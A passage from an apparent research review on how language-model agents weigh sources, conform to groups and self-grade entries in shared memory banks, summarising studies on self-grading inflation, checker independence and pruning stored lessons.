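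Their models also preferred any attributed table to one marked "No source available", whereas numbered people persuaded Hu and Qu's models no more than bare text did. This may be because an explicit statement that a source is missing sounds like a warning, while bare text draws no attention to the gap. If so, filling an empty author field with "unknown" could make models favor an entry less than if the field were left blank.

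Developers can't reliably find these preferences by asking models about them. In 38 of 195 comparisons, models named one kind of source as more credible but favored the other significantly more when the tables conflicted. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing evidence to a source changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing in the prompt confirms that the evidence came from that source.

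### Five levels of authority

If rank influenced models as it does people, stronger authority should produce more conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested this as part of a study of pluralistic ignorance, where most members of a group privately reject a rule but each believes the others support it. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 of 20 agents received private reasons to oppose a policy, such as a full return to the office, and the other four received reasons to support it. The policy's backing ranged from a few casual remarks by peers to an order from top leadership.

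Average conformity across eight models was between 80% and 88% at every level of authority, and it was highest with the weakest backing, a few casual remarks. The differences between levels were statistically significant across all 800 runs (p = 0.005), but they didn't follow the order of authority, and they weren't significant for six of the eight models when tested separately.

This is decent evidence against a simple rule that higher rank brings more deference, but the design could have hidden a real effect. Each level had its own scenarios, so the topic changed along with the authority. The prompt that generated the scenarios also required the authority's backing to make dissent "socially costly" at every level, including the one with only casual remarks. Conformity rates above 80% left little room for an increase. Part of the conformity also came from an instruction to fit in. Without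 that instruction or a statement that others seemed to agree, the rate ranged from 52% to 92% depending on the model.

The scoring may also have made the results less clear. A program searched each public statement for words such as "concerns" or "makes sense" and counted neutral statements as conformity. In a check on one model, its labels matched those of human readers 82% of the time, and it found less conformity than they did.

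The agents in this study were also deciding whether to voice or hide opinions, not judging which facts were correct. The result therefore doesn't contradict Schuster and colleagues, whose models had to choose between two claims and used the source as a clue. A model might ignore a chief executive's rank when deciding whether to speak up about office attendance, and still trust a civil registry on a date of birth.

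Bito et al. found some sign that a speaker can gain standing within a conversation. They added an invented history in which colleagues had repeatedly backed one speaker, and four of the six models then followed that speaker more often than a stranger. Some of this influence seemed to transfer to another person with the same shirt colour, but only in three models, and one showed the opposite effect.

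### Deference to a model's own kind

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that models deferred more to sources from their own group than to sources of equal rank from another group. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer, along with a unanimous wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time when the participants belonged to the model's own group, 7.6% when they belonged to another and 13.3% when they had no group label.

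Even meaningless groups had this effect. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from its own group 16.4% of the time and one from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. With real categories, models followed other AI systems (17.4%) more than they followed humans (11.8%). They also seemed to follow their own model family more than they followed unlabelled participants, but that difference was not statistically significant. These rates are far below the ones Hu and Qu reported, but Hu and Qu used different prompts and counted every switch from a correct answer to any wrong one.

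In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after actors had unanimously given a wrong answer, and they went along with it about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, this fell to about 5.5%. The models did not benefit from a dissenter in this way. A correct answer from someone in the same group as the majority changed almost nothing. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct answer came from the other group, the models followed the majority even more, at 21.4%.

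If this carries over to memory, a model merging five entries under its own name with one contrary entry under a rival's name could discount the contrary entry because of its label, even if that entry is correct. Claims of reliability had an even larger effect. Models followed wrong answers from "safety-aligned" participants 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% for participants without that credential.

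Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved the basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the differences between groups. This is encouraging because a developer can let a model reason during a nightly merge, though that may be less realistic for a cheap model that has to process thousands of entries.

### Why the stronger model's convention takes over

A model can also dominate a group without any label. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 24 agents repeatedly chose among three meaningless strings, such as "fmhja". Each agent remembered the last 20 strings it had heard. At every step, one agent read its memory and chose a string, and another agent added that string to its own memory. The agents ran on three models from the same family. Each model had its own string, and its agents started with memories full of that string.

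In all seven families tested, the population most often settled on the strongest model's string. In simpler contests between two models, the stronger one won 67% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Three models of similar size from different families split the wins much more evenly, at 39%, 36% and 25%.

The prompt contained nothing about the other agents, so the stronger model can't have won through prestige. Minegishi and colleagues attribute its success to how it used its own memory. A model with no bias would name each string as often as it appears there. The stronger models named the most common string more often than that, which is conformity bias towards their own notes. Strings from other agents still entered their memories but had less effect on what they said. For two strings, the paper's equation reduces to:

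$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = x(1-x)\,[\,w_1x - w_2(1-x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the share of the stronger model's string in what the agents say, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how strongly each model's string attracts the group. Time, $\tau$, is the number of times the agents' memories have turned over. The stronger model's string spreads once its share exceeds $w_2/(w_1+w_2)$. With the values fitted for the largest and smallest Gemma 4 models, 3.44 and 2.52, this threshold is 42%. The equation has the same form as Henrich's conformity formula with a small content bias, so the stronger model's advantage helps when the two strings are about equally common but would not make a string spread if only one agent in six used it.

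The explanation is plausible but not settled. The equation assigns each string a strength, although nothing in a string shows which model introduced it, and its predictions correlate only moderately (0.65) with the measured changes for Gemma 4. Whatever the explanation, when a strong model and several cheaper ones share a memory bank, the strong model's habits may well become the standard, even where they are no better. A strong model that mostly reads its own earlier entries may also repeat them especially consistently.

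### How well the results survive better controls

*The PIMMUR Principles* examined 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models and found that 91.1% broke at least one of six rules for valid design. Conformity studies did especially badly on the rule that the model should not be able to guess the experiment's purpose, with only about 16% passing. A model that recognises Asch's conformity experiment may reproduce the famous result when tested but behave differently in a real memory clean-up.

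The audit also repeated an experiment on herd behaviour. The original prompt gave a model the number of agents who had chosen each answer, while the new version presented the others' opinions as a round-table discussion. The odds that the model would change its answer were about 1.5 times as high with the explicit tally. The audit concludes that such group effects often "vanish or reverse" under proper controls, but this overstates the result here and in some of the other cases. In its repeat of a study of fake news, for instance, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33% when the prompt didn't include an instruction to show confirmation bias.

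*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) cites the audit and shows that better controls can shrink the effect of a group label. Agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When they couldn't keep any points, most models strongly favoured their own group. For the 12 OpenAI models with a clear bias, the median advantage was about 6 points, and it fell to about 2 when the agents could keep points. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed practically no label effect in either version.

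Agents responded more to what they had seen others do. When a scripted history showed their own group favouring the other group, all 15 OpenAI models did the same. When a member of their own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, the 11 stronger models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. This gives some reason to hope that strong models will give more weight to a source's record than to its name, though sharing points isn't the same as judging facts.

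Hu and Qu's main result holds up best against these standards, because removing the speaker is the missing control. Its lack of live interaction would be a flaw by the audit's criteria, but that matters little for a merging step, as with the retelling chains. The consensus study also meets most of the requirements, since its agents interacted and kept memories, and the prompt didn't mention agreement as a goal. A model might recognise the game, but it wouldn't learn from that which string to prefer.

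YS partly answers the objection by showing that much of the conformity remained without the instruction to fit in. The objection applies more strongly to the fruit vote and the group labels in Soffer and colleagues' study, because both prompts closely resemble well-known psychology experiments. In Chen's study, label effects shrank once a choice had a downside, and nobody has yet tested whether deference on factual questions shrinks in the same way.

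### Five wrong notes and one correct one

Suppose the online shop's memory bank contains the correct note about `--serial` and five versions of a wrong one: "Random failures in the payments tests mean nothing. Rerun them until they pass." The first wrong note came from one session, and later agents read it and saved it again in slightly different words. A merging step now has to turn the six notes into one entry.

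How much the five notes should count depends on where they came from. If there are only two possible answers and every independent note has a 65% chance of being right, five notes against one would make the majority's answer 92% likely:

$$\frac{(0.65/0.35)^{4}}{1+(0.65/0.35)^{4}} \approx 0.92$$

The exponent is 4 because the one contrary note cancels one of the five. But if all five notes are copies of one observation, they count as one note, which the contrary note cancels, so the probability is 50%.

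Software could collapse the duplicates before the model sees them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to this design. Two records from separate origins support the true answer, and copies of a single record support a false one. The model sees every copy without its origin, every copy with its origin and a rule to count each origin once, or only one record per origin. In the last case, the prompt is the same as if nobody had made copies, so the number of copies can't affect the result.

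In the shop, collapsing would only tie the correct note with the incorrect one, because each side has only one origin. It would also throw away real evidence if five sessions had investigated the failures separately and reached the same conclusion, because four of their notes would be removed.

Copies are also hard to recognise. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) uses MinHash, a standard method for finding texts that share many word sequences, to judge how many sources support a news claim. This method can fail in a memory bank because each consolidation changes the wording. Hu and Qu found that paraphrased lines were just as persuasive as identical ones, so copies the filter misses may have as much influence as those it catches.

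Another option is to keep one copy of the wrong note and label it "seen 5 times". None of these studies tested that label in a memory bank, so what follows is inference. This is probably the worst of the three treatments. The label hides the similar wording that might have warned the model that the notes were copies, and it suggests five confirmations where there was one. In the herd experiment, an explicit tally changed more answers than a discussion did, which is consistent with this. It would be more useful to count separate sessions in which an agent tried the advice and it worked.

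The developer could instead keep all six notes and label each with the session it came from. The labels would show that five of them share an origin, but the model would still have to use that information. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of shared origin. An explicit rule might help the others. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested an instruction to count each source once and found that its value depends on how the model behaves without it. Following the rule more closely didn't always improve the answers.

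Source labels would also expose lessons to models' preferences for credentials, popularity and their own kind. A plain session number seems safer than "verified" or a model's name, and software should write it so that no agent can give itself a better label. I expect the most reliable design to merge copies that share a recorded origin and keep links to each separate session, though no study has tested that combination on stored lessons.

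Even correct counting can't settle every case. Five agents could each rerun the failing tests, see them pass and independently conclude that the failures meant nothing. Their notes would be five separate observations with the same mistaken explanation. To decide between them and the note about `--serial`, the merging model would need the trajectories or a new trial in which an agent runs the tests many times with and without the flag.

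## Memory banks graded by their own author

A new trial can settle a dispute between notes, but agents often can't run one and must rely on their own grades. An entry could then keep its influence because the agent that wrote it found it convincing. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly.

In their notation, $r$ is the self-grade: 1 if the model considers its answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. $U$ is the answer's true value on the same scale, which the researchers know and the agent doesn't. The bias is $b = r - U$, so a wrong answer that the model approves has a bias of 1. The reuse count $n$ is the number of times the system later puts the entry in front of the agent. The "Echo Gap" exists when two conditions hold among wrong entries:

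$$E[b \mid U=0] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(b,n \mid U=0) > 0$$

The first means that wrong entries receive inflated grades on average. The second means that the system reuses the most inflated ones most.

Both conditions are easy to meet. A grade can't fall below 0, so one approved mistake is enough to make the average bias positive. Since $U$ is 0 for a wrong entry, its bias equals its grade, so any system that favors highly graded entries will tend to reuse the inflated ones more. Nearly every bank that ranks entries by self-grade will therefore have an Echo Gap, so it is more useful to ask how large the gap is and how much harm it does.

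### How often models approve their own mistakes

Asadolahi and colleagues had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones.

| Model | Wrong answers it graded as correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 26–35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 36–47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 49–58% |

The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, because they didn't determine the true answers in the same way for every model. Haiku's 31% may also be too low for the bank they used in later tests. Haiku had approved 144 of that bank's 300 entries, and only 15 of those 144 were correct. The other 129 make up at least 45% of all the wrong entries in the bank, so the 31% presumably comes from a different set of answers.

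A model that grades its own memory bank may show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own output above other models' output. Self-preference is hard to measure because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak rival's may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this problem by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give the same answer.

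The approval rates in the table don't include that comparison. A model may approve a wrong answer only because it still holds the false belief that produced it, and it might approve the same answer from anyone. If so, hiding the author's name from the grader would do little good.

### Two ways an inflated grade can spread an error

An inflated grade can make the system retrieve a wrong entry more often. Suppose the probability of retrieving an entry is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is its stored grade and a lower $T$ means a stronger preference for high grades. With perfect grading, wrong entries get a 0 and correct ones get a 1. If self-grading raises the wrong entries' grades to $b$, their share of retrievals grows by a factor of at most $e^{b/T}$.

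In a bank with 30 wrong and 70 correct entries and $T = 1$, the wrong entries get 13.6% of retrievals if grading is perfect. If the model instead approves all the wrong entries, they get 30%, which is 2.2 times as much. At $T = 1$, this factor can't exceed $e^1$, or about 2.7. At $T = 0.5$, approving the wrong entries raises their share from 5.5% to 30%, a factor of 5.5.

In both cases the wrong entries end up with 30%, which is their share of the bank, so even completely inflated grades are no worse here than no grades. The factor measures the loss compared with perfect grading. It covers a single round of retrieval, so it can't show that errors build up over time, although the paper calls the effect compounding.

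A false grade can also change how much the agent trusts an entry. Some systems retrieve entries only by their similarity to the current task but show the agent each entry's grade. If an agent follows 60% of the entries marked correct and 20% of those marked wrong, marking a wrong entry correct triples the chance that the agent follows it once retrieved, even though the system retrieves it no more often.

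### A model of the feedback loop

Asadolahi and colleagues studied trust using BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about real databases. The agent must turn each question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query. Before each question, the agent received the four most similar earlier questions, along with the queries it had written for them and the grades it had given those queries. It then wrote a new query, graded it and added it to the bank. The system never deleted or rewrote anything.

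Their feedback model tracks $p$, the share of trusted entries that are wrong, where "trusted" means that the agent graded them as correct. The agent's error rate rises with this share:

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$$

Here $e_0$ is the error rate with a clean bank, and $\kappa$ measures how much wrong entries mislead the agent. The self-grader approves a fraction $\ell$ of wrong answers and a fraction $s$ of correct ones. Out of all new answers, $e\ell$ are wrong and approved, and $(1-e)s$ are correct and approved. The wrong share of newly trusted entries is therefore:

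$$q(p) = \frac{e\ell}{e\ell + (1-e)s}$$

The BIRD runs gave $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. With a clean bank, the agent gets 32 of every 100 questions wrong and approves 24.3 of those answers. It also approves 61.2 of its 68 correct answers. Of the 85.5 trusted entries, 28% are wrong. If these entries make up the bank for the next round, the error rate rises to 43%, and so on:

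| Round | Wrong share of trusted entries at the start | Error rate | Wrong share of newly trusted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| 3 | 39% | 47% | 43% |
| 4 | 43% | 48% | 44% |

The share settles near 45%. It would approach that level more slowly in a bank that keeps its old entries, as this one did.

The loop levels off because the agent still gets many questions right whatever it reads. If wrong entries misled it more, with $\kappa = 0.6$, the share of wrong entries would settle at 72%. At $\kappa = 0.68$ the whole bank would eventually be wrong, because an agent that read only wrong entries would never answer correctly. A stricter grader that halved $\ell$ to 0.38 would bring the share down to 22%.

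In the actual bank, 42% of trusted entries were wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues take this as confirmation of the loop, since the model predicts 45% with feedback and only 28% without it. But the 28% starts from an error rate of 0.32, which comes from questions where none of the four retrieved entries was both wrong and trusted. Those were probably easier questions on average. An agent with no memory at all got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same self-grader had marked its answers, the wrong share of trusted entries would have been:

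$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.76}{0.476 \times 0.76 + 0.524 \times 0.90} \approx 0.43$$

A memory bank with no feedback could be just as corrupted as the observed one. The share of wrong entries rose during the run before levelling off, which fits the feedback model, but the match between 45% and 42% is weak evidence for that model.

The estimate of $\kappa$ has a similar problem. The agent's error rate rose from 32% when the retrieved entries included no trusted mistakes to 61% when all four were trusted mistakes. This could mean that bad entries misled the agent, or that it fails repeatedly on the same kind of question, such as any question about a confusingly named column. The slope was positive within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, which makes the second explanation less likely, but the levels are too broad to rule it out. The slope was also slightly steeper (0.44) when the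 researchers counted the eight most similar entries, although the agent had seen only four of them, so some of the relationship may come from hard topics rather than from what the agent read.

The measured rates also show that self-grading slightly favoured correct entries on BIRD. The grader approved 90% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones, so the covariance between correctness and trust in the Price equation was positive but small. About 46% of all the agent's answers were wrong, compared with 42% of those it trusted.

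### Why stronger judges helped so little

An obvious remedy is to have a better model regrade the entries. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on the 300 factual entries written by Haiku. They also tried asking Haiku the same question several times to see whether its answers agreed, having Haiku argue against its own answers, averaging the grades of three GPT-5.4 models, and checking each answer against retrieved documents. Each checker could lower an entry's grade but could not raise it or change the entry's content.

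Let $V$ be the checker's score and $\nu = V - U$ its error. A good checker's score should correlate strongly with the truth, and its errors should correlate only weakly with the author's bias. The last column below shows the resulting change in the correlation between the bank's grades and the truth, from an initial value of 0.22.

| Checker | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the author's bias | Improvement in the bank's grades |
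|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from Haiku | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Haiku arguing against itself | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

Lowering the grades of all the wrong entries and no others would have improved the correlation by 0.75, so the evidence check achieved most of the possible improvement. It lowered the grades of 123 trusted entries, none of them among the 15 correct ones. This raised the correct share of the trusted entries from 10% to 71%. Choosing 123 trusted entries at random would have included about 13 of the 15 correct ones.

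Larger GPT models judged the answers more accurately, but they also shared more of Haiku's mistakes. This is probably because models trained on similar text find the same false statements plausible. Favouritism towards one's own writing can't explain it, because the GPT models hadn't written the answers.

Panels fail for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is:

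$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more similar judges could never make the panel worth more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when it could use the correct answers. Many items were ambiguous, and Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people gave, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Factual mistakes in a memory bank could be more or less correlated than these.

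Nobody gave GPT-5.4 the same documents, so it isn't clear how much of the evidence check's success came from having them and how much from the way it used them. The pattern still makes sense, because a second model that reads "the failures come from a faulty compiler" can only judge whether that sounds right. A script that runs the payments tests 50 times with and without `--serial` can also be wrong, if the server is overloaded, for example, but there's no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as the author.

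### How independent a checker has to be

Asadolahi and colleagues state this as the "Error-Independence Assumption": a checker can correct a memory bank only if it tracks the truth and its errors are independent of the author's. Their derivation splits the checker's error into a part that repeats the author's bias and an unrelated part:

$$\nu = \beta b + \eta$$

If $\beta = 0$, the checker repeats none of the bias, and if $\beta = 1$, it repeats all of it. Moving each stored grade part of the way towards the checker's score then removes at most this fraction of the variance in the bias:

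$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

Suppose the variance of the unrelated errors is half that of the bias. A checker with $\beta = 0$ can remove 67% of the variance, one with $\beta = 0.5$ can remove 33%, and one with $\beta = 1$ can remove none. By the paper's formula, then, a checker that repeats part of the author's bias can still help, as GPT-5.4 did a little, and only one that repeats all of it is useless. This is a weaker requirement than full independence, which the paper calls a necessary condition.

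Adjusting the grades without a checker can't work either. If a correct entry and a wrong entry both have a grade of 1, any formula that uses only the grade will give both the same result. For example, subtracting a constant from every grade leaves the entries in the same order.

A checker that misses some errors can still help if it lowers the grades of only the entries it flags and enough of those entries are wrong. Let $g$ be the average gain from demoting a wrong entry and $h$ the average loss from demoting a correct one. Demotion helps if the share of flagged entries that are wrong exceeds $h/(g+h)$. If $g = h$, more than half of the flagged entries must be wrong.

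### Corrected grades on database questions

LUCID, the paper's correction method, applies this idea to the BIRD agent. It looks for three signs of trouble that can be detected without knowing the correct answer. A query may crash, time out or give different results when run twice. It may return nothing even though the question should have an answer. Or it may search for a name that isn't in the question, which often means the agent copied the name from an old entry. If LUCID finds any of these signs, it changes the stored grade from 1 to 0. The entry stays in the bank, where the agent can still read it as an example of what not to do.

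These checks miss many errors because a wrong query often runs without failing. But about 90% of the entries they flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all entries.

| Agent | First task order | Second task order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The agent using the bank of inflated grades still beat the agent without memory by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions. The feedback model predicts the opposite, with an error rate of 49% compared with 47.6% for the agent without memory. Useful material in the bank, such as table names and typical query structures, probably outweighed the mistakes. However, the difference is small enough that chance could explain it, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

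LUCID's gain over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one task order (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (2.1 to 5.6). The two agents started from the same setup and differed only in how the system set stored grades, so this result is much better evidence that trust matters than the estimate of $\kappa$ is. It doesn't show why the new grades helped. The agent may have stopped copying bad queries, or it may have learned something from seeing which ones failed. An agent whose self-grader could see the same crashes and empty results would be a useful comparison.

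The test was small, with two task orders on one benchmark, and the factual bank contained few correct entries. The experiments show that a wrong entry can keep the status of a correct one as long as nobody checks it. They don't show that agreeable entries outlast correct ones, because the system never removed anything. If a clean-up deleted low-graded entries, the wrong ones with good grades would survive. On BIRD, however, a larger share of the correct entries would survive as well.

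### ReasoningBank's gains from self-judged lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports large benefits from self-graded memory. Agents carried out tasks on websites, such as finding the date of a customer's first purchase. After each task, the model that had attempted it judged whether it had succeeded and wrote up to three lessons. It had separate instructions for explaining why a successful attempt worked and how to avoid a failure. The system kept every lesson without merging or pruning, and for each new task it retrieved the lessons from the most similar earlier one.

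Across 684 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the success rate rose by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points with three different models. On the shopping tasks, it was 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Retrieving lessons from four earlier tasks instead of one lowered the success rate to 44.4%.

The judge was right about 72.7% of the shopping attempts. To see whether its mistakes mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced its verdicts with the true ones and then flipped some of them at random. The agent did best when all the verdicts were correct, but its success rate hardly changed when between 70% and 90% were correct. The researchers conclude that the system is robust to the judge's errors.

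Randomly flipped verdicts are the least harmful kind of error. They are independent of the agent's own mistakes by design, so a false belief that affects many tasks will still get a bad verdict most of the time. A model judging its own work may approve that belief every time. A fairer test would keep the overall error rate the same but concentrate the false approvals on the mistakes the model is most likely to accept.

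In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank with newer models. Of the shopping-task attempts that Gemini 3 Flash labelled as successes, 52.9% had failed. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 59.5%. The paper's counts imply that Gemini approved roughly 48% of failed attempts and 55% of successful ones, so its verdicts carried very little information about which attempts had succeeded. The agents also relied heavily on the lessons, and more than 95% of Gemini's attempts explicitly mentioned at least one.

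ReasoningBank brought no overall gain in this study. With Gemini and a limit of ten steps per task, it solved 39.3% of the tasks on four websites, while a plain agent with the same limit solved about 41%. This shows that the benefits of self-judged lessons don't carry over automatically to a new model and setup. It doesn't refute the original result, because the original study used older models and allowed 30 steps, and in this study the plain agent ran on different code. Newer models may also already know much of what the lessons contain.

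The judge's weakness may come more from missing evidence than from a lack of ability. It sees the agent's reasoning, its final response and sometimes the last page, but not the pages before it. If the agent reports a total of $84.20, the judge can't tell whether it added up every order or only those on the first page. Hajimiri and colleagues argue that a stronger judge with the same input would have the same problem. They didn't test this, but the results from the factual banks also suggest it.

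Testing a lesson by running it isn't always reliable either. The same study examined a system that turns successful attempts into small programs and tests each program on a task before storing it. In the shopping tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's new program failed at its first step in 72% of these tests. In over half of those cases, the agent then finished the task another way, the judge recorded a success, and the system could store the broken program as verified.

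Asadolahi and colleagues reconcile their findings with ReasoningBank by saying that self-grading works when what looks right usually is right. That seems broadly correct, but a bank can also stay useful despite bad grades because a lesson can be sound even if the attempt behind it failed. For example, "Open the full order history, not just the recent orders" is good advice even if the agent then misread a date.

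### Accurate grades and misleading lessons

Conversely, a model can draw a bad lesson from a correctly labelled outcome. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task had two interchangeable tools, one of which had been clearly more reliable over hundreds of runs. In the main condition, an agent had chosen the more reliable tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson about this run using ReasoningBank's instructions for failures. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, along with the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

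Averaged over 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. Both prompts included the record of hundreds of runs, so the lesson added no new evidence about the tools, yet it sometimes outweighed the record.

After reading its own lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance". Some choices of the worse tool were defensible, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has just broken. The effect was much smaller, but still present, in tasks where the record stated that failures were independent.

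Lucky successes did almost no harm. When the worse tool had happened to work, the agent chose it in the next session 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Unlucky failures may have done more harm because the instructions for failures ask the model why the attempt failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. When Nakayashiki added a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the rate after an unlucky failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both outcomes, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model, and Nakayashiki didn't check whether they also stop a model from noticing that a tool really has broken.

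An independent checker would have approved the grades in this experiment, because the tool really did fail. The checker would have to test the lesson itself. *When Should Agents Remember?* proposes testing lessons before storing them. It found that lessons accumulate errors when a system selects them only for improving the attempt they came from. Its method therefore tries each new lesson temporarily on three kinds of tasks: those it should help with, those just outside its intended scope, and older tasks from the archive. The system then stores or narrows the lesson according to the results. For "Always run the tests with `--serial`", the second kind would include a module whose tests don't share a database, where the flag would only slow them down.

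## Pruning by track record or human approval

Testing every lesson before storing it takes extra runs. Storing lessons first and judging them later by their track record needs fewer. A lesson's track record is the results of the tasks in which the agent had it in its prompt. If the agent keeps failing after reading a lesson, the system deletes that lesson. This method has produced some of the best evidence that the share of good lessons in a memory bank can grow over time.

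### Strict admission and deletion by results

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared ways of filling and pruning the memories of three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies types of attack in network traffic. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Each memory entry paired an earlier task with the agent's answer, and the system retrieved the entries most similar to each new task as examples. The system never rewrote the entries, so transformation played no part. The table shows each agent's success rate.

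| What the system stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion by past results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Answers that passed a check against the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion by past results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

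Storing every answer was worse than never adding anything, because the agents copied their examples. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the new answer usually resembled the stored answer, even if the stored answer was wrong. The system then stored the new answer too, so a mistake could be copied again. Under strict admission, the same copying helped, since an agent that copies correct answers gets better as it collects more of them.

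When deleting by past results, the system removed an entry once that entry had been retrieved more than a set number of times and its average result was at or below a threshold. If those limits were five retrievals and one half, the system would delete an entry that had succeeded in two of eight tasks. Adding this rule to strict admission improved all three agents, by an average of 3 percentage points. Strict admission alone had a larger effect, with an average gain of 16 points over storing everything.

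The paper gives 10 points as the average gain from selective storage and deletion together, which seems to mix two very different cases. In the version that also deletes rarely retrieved entries, the reported scores imply an average gain of about 17 points when the system checks against correct answers, and about 4.5 when it relies on a language model's verdict. That version also saved a lot of space. With strict checks, the health-records agent reached 42.9% with 248 entries, compared with 13.0% with 2,411 entries when it stored everything. (The printed formula for this version deletes an entry only if it fails both tests, which would leave more entries than either test alone. The actual banks were smaller, so the experiments presumably deleted entries that failed either one.)

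Deleting entries based on their results can also remove ones that are correct but unhelpful. In a comparison by Xiong and colleagues, a pruned bank of the agent's own answers could outperform one in which the retrieved answers were replaced with correct ones. The deleted entries tended to look similar to a new task but call for a different answer. A track record can therefore identify unhelpful entries that checking each one for correctness would miss.

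With a language model as the judge, however, the same rule lowered the success rate on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, well below what the agent achieved with only its starting examples. Xiong and colleagues think the judge knew too little about the tasks and sometimes removed good entries, a weakness it shares with self-grades. An agent in normal use rarely has the correct answer to compare with. Passing tests or a developer's acceptance of a change may substitute well enough in some kinds of work, but the results from the model judge suggest that deleting nothing is better than relying on a poor grader to decide what to delete.

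### Keeping what the agent uses

Use can also determine which lessons a system preserves, without any grading. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, an agent that repeatedly condenses its own history. When the agent recalls and uses an old lesson, the lesson becomes part of its recent history, and the next consolidation combines it with what the agent has just learned. An unused lesson becomes more abstract with each round of condensing. Hippocam has no importance scores or expiry dates. It keeps the original messages beneath each summary, so it can open a summary and read the details.

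Zeng and colleagues compared Hippocam with six other memory systems on eight measures, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hippocam was best or tied for best on seven. On the eighth, ScienceWorld, it scored 81.9%, lower than ACE at 91.9% and A-Mem, another memory system, at 87.2%. In ALFWorld, the game about household chores, Hippocam completed 97.8% of tasks, the same as ACE and well above the model's 78.4% without memory. On a test of memory over long, interleaved conversations, it scored 88.7%, compared with 50.4% for the next best system.

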